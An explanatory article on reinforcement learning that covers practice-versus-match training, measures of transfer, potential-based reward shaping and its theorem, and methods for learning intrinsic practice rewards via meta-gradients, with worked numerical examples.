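# Training agents on practice tasks with shaped rewards, and when practice improves the match

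## What are practice and match, and how is transfer between them measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In the simplest case, the program trains on the task it will have to perform. Often it spends part of its training on something else. For example, a robot might rehearse a grasp while the building is empty, or a game-playing program might bat a ball against a wall before it plays an opponent. Such training is practice, and the task that counts is the match. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied whether practice improves performance in the match, because training on the real task is often slow or possible for only a few hours a day.

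### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes a state, a description of the current situation (such as where the ball is and how fast it is moving), and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network. Training changes the policy so that behavior that earns more reward becomes more common. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

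The agent is trained to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates its effect with a column of five cells. Reaching the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the episode stops at either end of the column. An agent in the middle cell can go straight down and reach the bottom on its second move, for a return of γ. It can also step up first and come back, which delays the reward to the fourth move and makes the return γ³. With γ = 1, both routes have the same return, so the agent has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0, both returns are 0, since only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, the direct route has the higher return, 0.9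 compared with about 0.73 for the detour.

Many tasks have a sparse reward, which is zero except at rare events such as winning. A chess program rewarded only with +1 for a win starts out playing more or less at random, and it may lose many games before its reward distinguishes good moves from bad ones. One remedy is a shaped reward, which adds hints, such as points for progress. Hints can backfire, as in Murphy's example of a soccer agent that earns points for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. However, a theorem from 1999 identifies a form of hint that leaves the best policy unchanged. Another remedy is to let the agent practice on a task that is easier, or at least more informative, than the match.

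### Practice and match

*How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the terms "practice" and "match" from sport and named the setup "practice-match". The match is the task, environment and reward that count in the final evaluation. Practice is a period of training in which the match reward is absent or replaced, often in a different environment. For example, a tennis player might practice for a match by hitting a ball against a wall. The wall always returns the ball, so the player gets many strokes in, but there is no score and no opponent. Older work mostly uses the terms "source task" and "target task".

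One of Rajendran and colleagues' examples is an office robot that practices in the evenings for its daytime work. Suppose its job is to empty bins, and it earns +1 for each bin. This is the extrinsic reward, which defines success in the match. Nobody puts out bins in the evening, so the robot can't earn that reward then, and it needs a different reward for practice. Its builders could give it a point for every clean grip on a practice handle. That would be a proxy reward, meaning any reward that replaces the match reward because it is easier to obtain. Or its own software could generate a bonus for reaching corners of the building it has rarely visited. That would be an intrinsic reward, which a learning system produces internally to drive learning and which does not define success.

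Two separate questions follow: which signal the agent should practice on, and when the effects of practice carry over to the match. The robot's builders could choose the right signal and still find that practice doesn't carry over, because the robot becomes very good at gripping the practice handle but the daytime bins are twice as heavy. They could also give it a perfect replica of the office and waste the evening by rewarding the wrong thing.

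### What can differ between practice and match

Practice can differ from the match in its reward, its environment, or the range of situations from which episodes start. A standard test problem called mountain car illustrates all three. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, and it receives a reward of −1 for every time step it takes. Taylor and Stone (2009) list how two versions of this problem can differ in their survey of the field, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. A designer can change the reward, for instance by basing it on the car's distance from the goal. The designer can also change the environment, by giving the car a stronger motor or making the road more slippery, or start each episode with the car somewhere else on the slope.

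Each change carries a different risk. After practice with a different reward, the agent may have learned how the car handles but still drive toward the wrong place. After practice with a stronger motor, it may aim for the right hilltop but misjudge the run-up. With different starting positions, what it learns about the car and the goal still holds in the match, but it may practice on parts of the hill that rarely matter there and never visit the parts that do.

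It is easy to overlook that practice can differ from the match in its starting situation, because the rules stay the same. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) includes the starting situation in its formal definition of a task, alongside the states, the actions, the reward and the way the environment responds. For physical robots, setting it up can also take the most work. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024), a robot practiced sweeping toys into a bin. Nobody was there to reset the room, so the robot sometimes had to chain up to 19 skills to reach a position from which it could sweep once.

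Experiments often change more than one of these things at once. When Rajendran and colleagues had an agent practice the video game Pong against a wall, they removed both the opponent and the score, so a disappointing result could come from either change. In a smaller test, where the agent carries trash to a bin in a corridor, they kept the environment identical and replaced only the reward, which makes the cause of a result much easier to identify.

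### When the practice happens

The simplest schedule puts all the practice before the match. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026), an agent explores a set of connected rooms with no goal, and only afterwards receives a location to reach. The drawback is that there are no match results during practice to judge whether it is useful.

When an agent alternates between matches and practice, what happens in a match can shape what it practices next. For example, Rajendran and colleagues' Pong agent practices for 3,000 time steps after every match.

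In the third schedule, practice fills idle time. It usually alternates with matches too, but the trainer does not choose the length of the gaps, and the agent could not have played a match during them. Kumar and colleagues divide a robot's day into "task time", when a person has given it a goal, and "free time", when it can try to improve however it likes. In *Deliberate Practice*, Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026) also assume that the number of practice episodes that fit in the downtime is known in advance. With 30 episodes, their robot learns to work a toaster, which is worth 1 point of reward at breakfast. With 60, it learns to open and close a microwave instead, because hot oatmeal is worth 2 points.

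Language-model assistants also have idle time between sessions. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to update an assistant's network weights on repaired versions of that day's work, then scores the assistant on the following days' tasks. It also reserves 20 families of tasks for a held-out test, which is an evaluation on cases the agent neither trained on nor chose.

### Measuring transfer

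Transfer is the change in match performance that practice causes. It is negative if practice makes performance worse. To measure transfer, an experimenter trains two otherwise identical agents on the match, one of which has practiced, and compares their learning curves. Taylor and Stone describe five measures of transfer, three of which are the most useful.

The first measure is the head start, or "jumpstart", which is how much better the practiced agent scores before it has learned anything from the match itself. It doesn't measure later learning, so an agent with a large head start may still learn more slowly than the agent it is compared with. The second measure, "time to threshold", is how long each agent needs to reach a set score. Which agent does better can depend on the score chosen. The third measure is the final score once learning has leveled off. It is often hard to tell when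 that has happened, and two agents can reach the same final score after very different amounts of training.

One of the remaining two measures is the area under the learning curve, which is the total reward collected during training. The other, the transfer ratio, is the area with practice minus the area without it, divided by the area without it. Areas of 1,000 with practice and 500 without give a ratio of 1.0. Taylor and Stone point out that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If a bonus for finishing an episode adds 500 to both areas, the ratio drops to 0.5, even though neither agent behaves differently. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later survey, defines the transfer ratio as the ratio of the two agents' final scores, so transfer ratios from different papers may not be comparable.

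None of these measures specify what goes on the horizontal axis, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose two agents play matches that last 1,000 time steps each. One agent only plays matches, while the other practices for 3,000 steps before each match and so uses 4,000 steps per match in total.

| Match number | Score, no practice | Total steps, no practice | Score, with practice | Total steps, with practice |
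|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 10,000 | 10 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 9 | 20,000 | 14 | 80,000 |
| 40 | 14 | 40,000 | 17 | 160,000 |
| 80 | 17 | 80,000 | 18 | 320,000 |
| 160 | 18 | 160,000 | 18 | 640,000 |

Practice looks helpful when measured per match played but harmful when measured per training step. The practicing agent starts 2 points ahead and reaches a score of 14 in half as many matches. However, it takes 80,000 steps to reach that score, while the agent that never practiced takes 40,000 and leads 14 to 10 at that point. Both agents reach the same final score by either measure.

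The arithmetic behind the reversal is short. Let M₀ be the number of matches needed to reach the set score without practice and M₁ the number with it. Let L be the length of a match and P the amount of practice per match. Practice saves total steps only if

M₁(L + P) < M₀L, or equivalently M₀/M₁ > 1 + P/L.

In the table, practice halves the number of matches, so the left side is 2. The agent takes three practice steps for every match step, so the right side is 4. If a practice step uses fewer resources than a match step, P shrinks in proportion. For these two agents, practice breaks even when a practice step uses a third of the resources of a match step.

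The right count depends on what is scarce. Rajendran and colleagues argue for counting matches in cases like the office robot, because canceling the evening's practice would not make the next working day come sooner. That seems right when practice uses idle time, but it is much less convincing when practice and match both run in a simulator on the same computer, where every practice step could have been a match step. They report both counts, and practice came out ahead on both in Pong, but only when counting matches in Pac-Man.

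Narvekar and colleagues call transfer "weak" when the experimenter ignores practice time and "strong" when the learning curve accounts for it, for example by starting further to the right. The weak standard is easier to meet and has been the usual one. Only five of the 38 works in Taylor and Stone's comparison table counted the agent's practice time.

Papers published since that survey still count practice differently. In *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (2019), time to threshold includes every action in the whole training sequence, whereas the equivalent measure in *Matrix-Space Reinforcement Learning for Reusing Local Transition Geometry* (2026) includes only steps on the final task. The room-exploration experiments in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* divide the practice steps among all the goals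 the agent might later receive, which gives roughly 65–75 steps per goal. This per-goal figure is fair if the agent goes on to receive many goals, but an agent that receives only one has still taken all the practice steps, which would be 21,000 for 300 possible goals at 70 steps each.

Chance also affects the results. Two training runs of the same program can end with very different scores just because they started from different random values, and Murphy warns that this variation makes it hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. Researchers usually deal with this by repeating the whole comparison. Rajendran and colleagues average 10 runs for each Atari curve, and Vats and colleagues average 5 in a simulated table-clearing task. When results span several environments, Murphy relays a recommendation to average only the middle half of the scores, so that one extreme run cannot distort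 the result, and to report the uncertainty. A head start of 2 points, like the one in the table, would be weak evidence if it came from a single pair of runs.

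## When can a shaped reward be added without changing what the agent should do?

The mildest change a trainer can make to practice is to keep the match reward and add shaped rewards as hints. The agent may then collect the shaped rewards without ever winning the match.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20–50 meters. It earned rewards on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal, and the rest went unpunished, so it had learned a good policy for a reward that didn't match the task.

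Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account and illustrate the fault with numbers. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each forward-and-back pair gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this pair for long enough collects more reward than the goal gives.

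Murphy's ball-touching soccer agent has the same problem, since it loses nothing when the ball rolls away.

### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their remedy is to charge the agent for losing progress as well as paying it for making progress. The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its normal reward,

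F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential the designer chooses, even a poor one.

The proof takes only a few lines. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks toward zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not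 change their ranking. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, by the same margin.

A very small environment can show the difference between a naive bonus and a potential-based one. From state A, the agent can step to B. From B, it can step back to A or move on to a goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. One designer adds a naive bonus of 1 for each step from A to B. Another adds a potential-based bonus, with a potential of 1 at B and 0 everywhere else.

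| | Match reward only | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Step from B back to A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Step from B to the goal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Return from looping forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Return from going straight to the goal | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With the naive bonus, a looping agent receives 1 on every second step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Finishing gives a return of only 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the agent should loop forever. With the potential-based bonus, the agent receives 0.9 on the way to B and loses 1 on the way back. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.9, so each lap adds zero to the return. Finishing gives 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, the same as with no bonus, because the agent starts at A, where the potential is zero.

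The condition on final states is easy to forget. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes it in the definition of a potential. Suppose the agent could also leave B by falling into a ditch, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, and suppose the designer gave the ditch a potential of 5. Falling in would then give a shaped reward of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, more than the 3 for reaching the goal.

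### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any bonus that cannot be written as a difference of potentials in this way, there is some environment and some match reward for which adding the bonus changes which policy is best. The bonus may still be harmless in other environments, including the one the designer cares about.

In the example with A and B, the naive bonus makes looping better than finishing only when it exceeds about 0.84. A bonus of 0.1 makes looping worth 0.53 and finishing worth 3.7, so the agent should still finish, even though no potential produces that bonus. But if the goal were worth 0.4 instead of 4, the same bonus would make looping the better choice, at 0.53 compared with 0.46. A designer who knows the environment well can choose a naive bonus that works. Most designers don't know it that well, and the potential-based form is meant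 for them.

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes of reward are safe in one fixed environment. The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one if there is a function Ψ, which plays the part of a new value for each state, such that the expected value of

new reward + γΨ(s′)

is equal to Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before, and smaller than Ψ(s) for every other action. Potential-based bonuses always meet this condition. So does the bonus of 0.1, with Ψ(A) = 3.7 and Ψ(B) = 4, because stepping back from B gives only 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.33.

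That wider freedom depends on the agent always taking the best action. Skalse and colleagues also considered agents that choose at random but favor better actions, with the odds set by how much better they are. For these agents, potential-based bonuses still leave behavior unchanged. The only other safe change is to move reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's average reward. The bonus of 0.1 is not safe because, at B, it reduces the goal's advantage over turning back from 0.76 to 0.67, so the agent turns back a little more often. Many learning programs choose actions partly at random to keep exploring, so this stricter result is more relevant to them during training.

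### Choosing a useful potential

A safe bonus can still be useless, since the theorem allows a potential of zero everywhere, which adds nothing. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the return that the best policy would get from each state. In the example, that is 3.6 at A and 4 at B. The total reward is then 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0 for the step from A to B, 4 − 4 = 0 for the step from B to the goal, and 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76 for the step from B back to A. Every good move now gives zero and the bad move gives less, so the agent can see its mistake immediately instead of having to learn about a goal further on.

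A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so the practical advice is to estimate them. Klassen describes two potentials that Ng and colleagues built this way. In the first, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The agent should therefore make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the estimate is minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. In a 10-by-10 grid, the starting corner is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −22.5.

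In the second case, the agent has to pick up four flags in order on its way to the goal. With n flags collected, the potential is

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where t is an estimate of how long the direct trip takes. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. This amounts to a reward for subgoals, and it is a safe one because the state includes a record of the flags already collected. An agent cannot collect the first flag twice, whereas it can touch a soccer ball as often as it likes.

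### The same effect without any bonus

For at least one family of learning programs, potential-based shaping is equivalent to the simpler step of changing the learner's initial value estimates. A Q-learner keeps a table of Q-values, each of which estimates the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. After every step, it moves the relevant entry part of the way toward the reward it just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, compares a Q-learner that receives the potential-based bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

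Given the same experiences, the two learners change their tables by the same amounts at every step. Suppose the first learner's entries start at zero, the second's start at the potentials, and each update moves an entry halfway toward its target. In the A and B example, the first learner receives a bonus of 0.9 for stepping from A to B, so it raises its entry for that step by 0.45. The second receives no bonus, but it discounts B's starting value of 1 to 0.9, so it also raises its entry by 0.45. When they step back to A, both lower their entries for that move by about 0.3.

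The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. So both learners will behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values. Such rules include always taking the best action, occasionally taking a random one, and drawing actions with odds that depend on the differences between their values. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods such as Sarsa, the algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm used for their bicycle. He recommends setting the starting values and skipping the bonus when the states are stored in a table, but thinks the bonus may still be worth having when the range of states is continuous.

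The equivalence also explains how a bad potential slows learning. If an agent has to find a distant goal and its starting Q-values are too low, the number of steps it needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the starting values are too high and the environment has no randomness, the number grows only polynomially, because the agent lowers its estimate of each action that falls short and moves on to something it has not tried. Suppose the designer gives B a potential of −10 and the agent can also wait at A for a reward of zero. Going to the goal is still worth 3.6, but the first step now gives a reward of −9, so the agent will mostly wait until exploration happens to take it through B to the goal. Ng and colleagues also tried half of their distance-based estimate on the grid. Halving it keeps the starting values optimistic, which is a sensible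 precaution when the estimate is rough.

### What the theorem does not cover

For a practicing agent, the theorem's most important limit is that it concerns a bonus added to the match reward, which is often missing during practice. If the agent receives only a potential-based bonus, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the office robot would learn nothing from it in the evening. Its builders need a reward that favors some policies over others, either written by hand or learned by the system, and the theorem gives no guarantee about any such reward.

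The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy applies only when both rewards are used in the same environment. If a designer shapes the practice reward for mountain car and also gives the car a stronger motor, the shaping doesn't change the best way to drive the strong car, but the guarantee doesn't cover how well that policy works with the weak motor.

The theorem is about the best possible policy, but a trainer who stops after a day gets whatever policy the agent has learned by then. Two agents with the same ideal policy can have learned very different amounts in that time, which is why trainers add hints. Shaping can speed up learning or, with a potential like −10 at B, slow it down, and the theorem holds in both cases.

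The last gap arises with neural networks, which do not store a separate entry for each state. Training adjusts a network gradually toward one of many policies that do reasonably well. Shaping does not change how those policies rank, but it can affect which one training reaches. In games against an opponent, the best policy also depends on how the opponent plays. Lu et al. (2011) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of such games unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. But a program that learns by playing against itself may finish training far from an equilibrium.

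### Two tests in Generals.io

Researchers have had two chances to see how much this matters in the strategy game Generals.io. Two players expand across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. The match reward, +1 for winning and −1 for losing, arrives only after hundreds of turns.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, found that an agent trained by self-play on this reward alone quickly became very aggressive, spending most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players could fend it off. They added a potential based on the agent's advantage in land, army and castles (squares that produce extra troops). The shaped agent built up its resources, took fewer risks, and won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one, which suggests that shaping is close to essential.

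A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs without shaped rewards. It beat the player the community regards as the best of all time 189–67. It also beat the older agent, which was trained with shaped rewards, 22–1, and the one loss was due to a connection failure.

They also ran a smaller controlled comparison, with four training runs on the plain reward and four on a shaped one, all with otherwise identical settings. Each shaped run shared its random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, with one of the plain runs. After 24 hours, the shaped runs led by about 150 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess on which a lead of that size means winning roughly 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to about 90 points.

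The shaped runs were slightly behind for the first 1,500 of about 10,000 training rounds, then led in all four pairs from round 2,500 to round 6,000. By the end, two pairs were level, at +2 and −1 Elo, while the shaped runs in the other two still led by 152 and 219. Because the pairs ended so differently, the average final lead of about 90 Elo is a poor guide to what any single run would gain.

The two tests conflict less than they seem to. A win rate of 71.9% corresponds to about 163 Elo, very close to the shaped agent's lead after 24 hours in the later comparison. Straka and colleagues then kept training, and the lead shrank. They expect it to shrink further with more training. Their full-scale agent trained on roughly ten times as many game turns as the runs in the comparison, but they did not train a shaped agent at that scale. Their result shows that an agent can become superhuman in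 this game without shaping, but a shaped agent might have got there sooner.

The setups also differ in ways that could affect the value of a hint.

| | Straka and Schmid | Straka and colleagues (controlled comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Network trained to imitate players in 16,320 human games | Random network |
| Network type | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Potential | Land, army and castles | Land and army |
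| Trained agents compared | One shaped, one unshaped | Four shaped, four unshaped |
| Games won by shaped agents | 71.9% | 75% after 24 hours, 65% after 48 |

The earlier result comes from one agent of each kind. The 2,000 games between them are enough to tell which of the two is stronger, but another pair of training runs might have given a different result.

Computing power may matter more than anything in the table. Straka and Schmid's simulator ran at about 3,500 turns per second on a 12-core processor. At that speed, the 36 hours they spent on their best agent would cover about 450 million turns, while each run in the later comparison covered about 1.3 billion in its first 24 hours. Straka and Schmid said they used shaping because the games were long and their computing power was limited.

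The later agents also had help from easier starting positions. A random network almost never captures a general at the normal distance, so all eight runs began with the two generals only 2–6 squares apart, and the distance increased as the agent improved. Straka and colleagues report that training at full distance from the start was not effective. The plain reward worked in a setup where wins were already common enough to learn from, so these runs don't show that sparse rewards work without help.

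### Fading the hints out

If hints are mainly useful early on, a trainer can reduce them as training proceeds. The usual method is to multiply the bonus by a coefficient that falls from 1 to 0, so the agent ends up learning from the match reward alone. In the A and B example, fading the naive bonus of 1 makes finishing the best policy again once the coefficient drops below about 0.84. The agent may still keep looping after that, because habits learned from a shaped reward can persist after the reward is gone, and after thousands of steps of looping it may have little experience of the goal.

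A potential-based bonus can be faded safely if the trainer changes its coefficient only between episodes, because scaling the bonus by a constant leaves it potential-based. Changing the coefficient partway through an episode stops the gains and losses from cancelling. For example, an agent that steps to B while the coefficient is 1 earns 0.9. If the coefficient falls to 0.5 before the agent steps back, it loses only 0.5, so it gains from a round trip that should have added nothing to its return.

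A potential-based bonus hardly needs to be faded out. Wiewiora's equivalence shows that it affects a Q-learner exactly as a set of starting values would, and experience gradually overwrites starting values. The Generals.io comparison is consistent with this, since the shaped runs' lead shrank even though they kept their bonus throughout. However, those agents are neural networks, so the equivalence does not strictly apply to them.

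The case for fading is much stronger for bonuses that are not potential-based, because their bias lasts as long as the bonus does. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, robotics has mostly relied on such bonuses, while most studies of potential-based ones have used grids and other small problems. As an alternative to a fixed schedule, *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* describes a system for simulated two-legged walking that works out its bonus from its own early experience, on the grounds that a designer cannot express everything useful as a fixed bonus.

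Little direct evidence supports fading. It could be tested in Generals.io by taking the shaped runs at 24 hours, when their lead was largest, and training them for another day on the plain reward. Straka and colleagues left the bonus on at every stage, so we don't know whether those runs would have kept more of their lead if the bonus had been removed then.

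## How can an agent learn the reward it practices on?

The office robot has no match reward to shape in the evening, so its builders could write a practice reward by hand. They could also have the robot adjust its own practice reward and keep the changes that improve its daytime work. Methods for the second approach grew out of a question from around 2010 about which reward would lead a given learner to the best results.

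### The optimal reward problem

A reward usually does two jobs: it defines success, and it guides the agent's learning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. In their framework, a fitness function F scores the agent's whole life, for example by how much food it ate, while the agent learns from a reward r that may be quite different. The optimal reward problem is to find the r that maximizes

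E[F(h)],

where h is the history of a lifetime spent learning from r, and the average covers all the environments the agent might face.

The designer's own reward is one of the candidates for r, so the best r does at least as well as that reward. It can do much better if the agent has a short lifetime, little memory or some other limit that keeps it from finding the best policy.

One experiment by Singh and colleagues closely resembles practice followed by a match. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small grid with boxes in two corners. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. After that, every closed box contained food, but the agent had to open the box and eat on the next step. They tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a positive reward after a meal and −0.05 on most hungry steps, but only −0.01 when a box was half open. This small difference was enough to make the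 agent move around opening empty boxes, so it already knew the route when the food arrived.

In another experiment, a worm lay at the end of one of three dead-end corridors, and the agent could see it only when standing on it. An agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, because its model of the world wrongly predicted food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward found gave most of its weight to actions the agent had not tried recently, and with this reward the first agent ate about 409.

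A potential-based bonus could not have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the policy that looked best to an agent with this faulty model was the one that got stuck. Singh and colleagues also note that the effect of such a bonus wears off with learning, as Wiewiora's equivalence implies. In the box experiment, it might have worn off before there was any food.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used the same corridors, but made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. With no planning, the agent acted randomly whatever its reward. With eight steps or more, it could always plan its way to the worm, and no other reward beat the designer's. At depths between these, the optimized reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that an agent with no limits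 would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's.

All these results came from trying many rewards and simulating whole lifetimes with each, which is far too slow for a reward with thousands of parameters. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), a second paper by the same three researchers, replaced this search with small adjustments to the reward during the agent's life. The method worked only for agents that choose actions by looking ahead, not for agents that learn a policy.

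### Following a reward through the learning step

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, found a way to do the same for agents that learn a policy. Such an agent has policy parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. After taking action a in state s, a policy-gradient learner changes θ by

α × G × ∇θ log πθ(a|s).

Here πθ(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the gradient ∇θ gives the direction to move θ to raise that probability. G is the return that followed the action, and α is the step size. Actions that led to high returns therefore become more likely.

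Zheng and colleagues' agent learns from the match reward plus an intrinsic reward, which comes from a second network with parameters η. Changing η changes the intrinsic reward and therefore G. That changes the updated policy parameters θ′, and with them J_ex, the expected match return. The chain rule multiplies these effects together:

∇η J_ex = (∇η θ′)(∇θ′ J_ex).

A meta-gradient is the derivative of match performance with respect to a training setting, taken through the learning step that the setting affects. An agent can use it to change the intrinsic reward so that learning from that reward improves match performance.

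On 15 Atari games, the agent with a learned reward beat the standard agent every time, by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison favors the new method somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues searched over up to 24 settings per game for their agent but used the default settings for the standard agent. They also tested five simulated walking and running bodies, and gave the match reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved results for four bodies and worsened them for the fifth, a four-legged body called Ant.

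In the variation most relevant to practice, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone. The agents did about as well as before on three of the five bodies, worse on one and better on another. So an agent can learn its policy entirely from a learned reward, though in these runs the match reward was always available to correct η.

### The practice-match algorithm

Rajendran and colleagues adapted the method to an agent that gets its match reward only during matches. The agent's network takes an extra input that indicates practice or match, so the agent can behave differently in each. Each round consists of three updates.

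1. The agent plays a match and learns from the extrinsic reward: θ′ = θ + α_m ∇θ J_ex.
2. It practices and learns from the current practice reward: θ″ = θ′ + α_p ∇θ′ J_in, where J_in is the expected return from that reward.
3. It adjusts the practice reward: η′ = η + β(∇η θ″)(∇θ″ J_ex).

In the third update, β is another step size. The factor ∇η θ″ measures how the practiced policy would have differed if the practice reward had been slightly different. The agent can work it out from its record of the practice session, because η enters the practice update only through the return:

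∇η θ″ = α_p × (∇η r₀ + γ∇η r₁ + γ²∇η r₂ + …) × ∇θ′ log πθ′(a|s),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the practice rewards from the action onward. The factor ∇θ″ J_ex measures which changes to the practiced policy would raise the match return, and the agent can estimate it only from a match.

In a one-parameter example of the algorithm, a match consists of a single choice, and the right action gives a reward of 1. The agent picks it with probability p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the expected match return is p. Practice offers the same choice but gives a reward of η for the right action. The example sets all step sizes to 1 and ignores the match update.

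The slope of σ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0. With η = 0.2, practice moves θ by 0.2 × 0.25, to 0.05. A small increase in η would move θ further by a quarter of that increase, so ∇η θ″ is 0.25. The slope of the match return at θ = 0.05 is almost exactly 0.25. The product of these two values is about 0.062, so η rises to about 0.262. The next practice session will move θ by about 0.066 instead of 0.05.

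| θ before practice | Probability of the right action | Change in θ from practice | Change in η |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 |

At θ = 5, η changes little because the agent almost always picks the right action, so a better practice reward could not help much. At θ = −5, the agent still has almost everything to learn, but η changes just as little because a single practice step hardly affects the match. The algorithm evaluates the practice reward only by the effect of the latest step and does not measure the cumulative effect of a hundred such steps.

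A bad starting value can also make practice harmful at first. If η starts at −0.2 and θ at 0, practice lowers the agent's match performance for four rounds before η turns positive.

A real agent estimates ∇θ″ J_ex from matches it has played. If it never receives a match reward, the estimate is zero and η does not change. A beginner at θ = −5 would receive a reward in only about one match in 150, and the rest would leave η unchanged. Rajendran and colleagues acknowledge that very sparse or delayed match rewards remain a serious problem for their method.

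### Using the next match or the previous one

The match data for the third update can come from before or after the practice session. In the next-match variant, the agent plays a match with its new policy θ″ and uses the result. This tests the practiced policy directly, but η can't change until the match is over.

In the previous-match variant, the agent reuses its record of the match it played before practicing. It chose those actions with the old policy θ, so it has to reweight them by how likely each policy was to choose them. The standard form of this correction, which Zheng and colleagues used in 2018, is

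∇θ″ J_ex ≈ G_ex × ∇θ″ πθ″(a|s) / πθ(a|s),

where G_ex is the match return that followed the action. The equation that Rajendran and colleagues printed has logarithms in both places, with ∇θ″ log πθ″(a|s) on top and log πθ(a|s) below. This is almost certainly a misprint. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the printed formula would push η in the wrong direction. In the one-parameter example, the standard form gives an average of 0.25 and raises η to 0.262, as it should. The printed form gives about −0.35 and would lower η to about 0.112.

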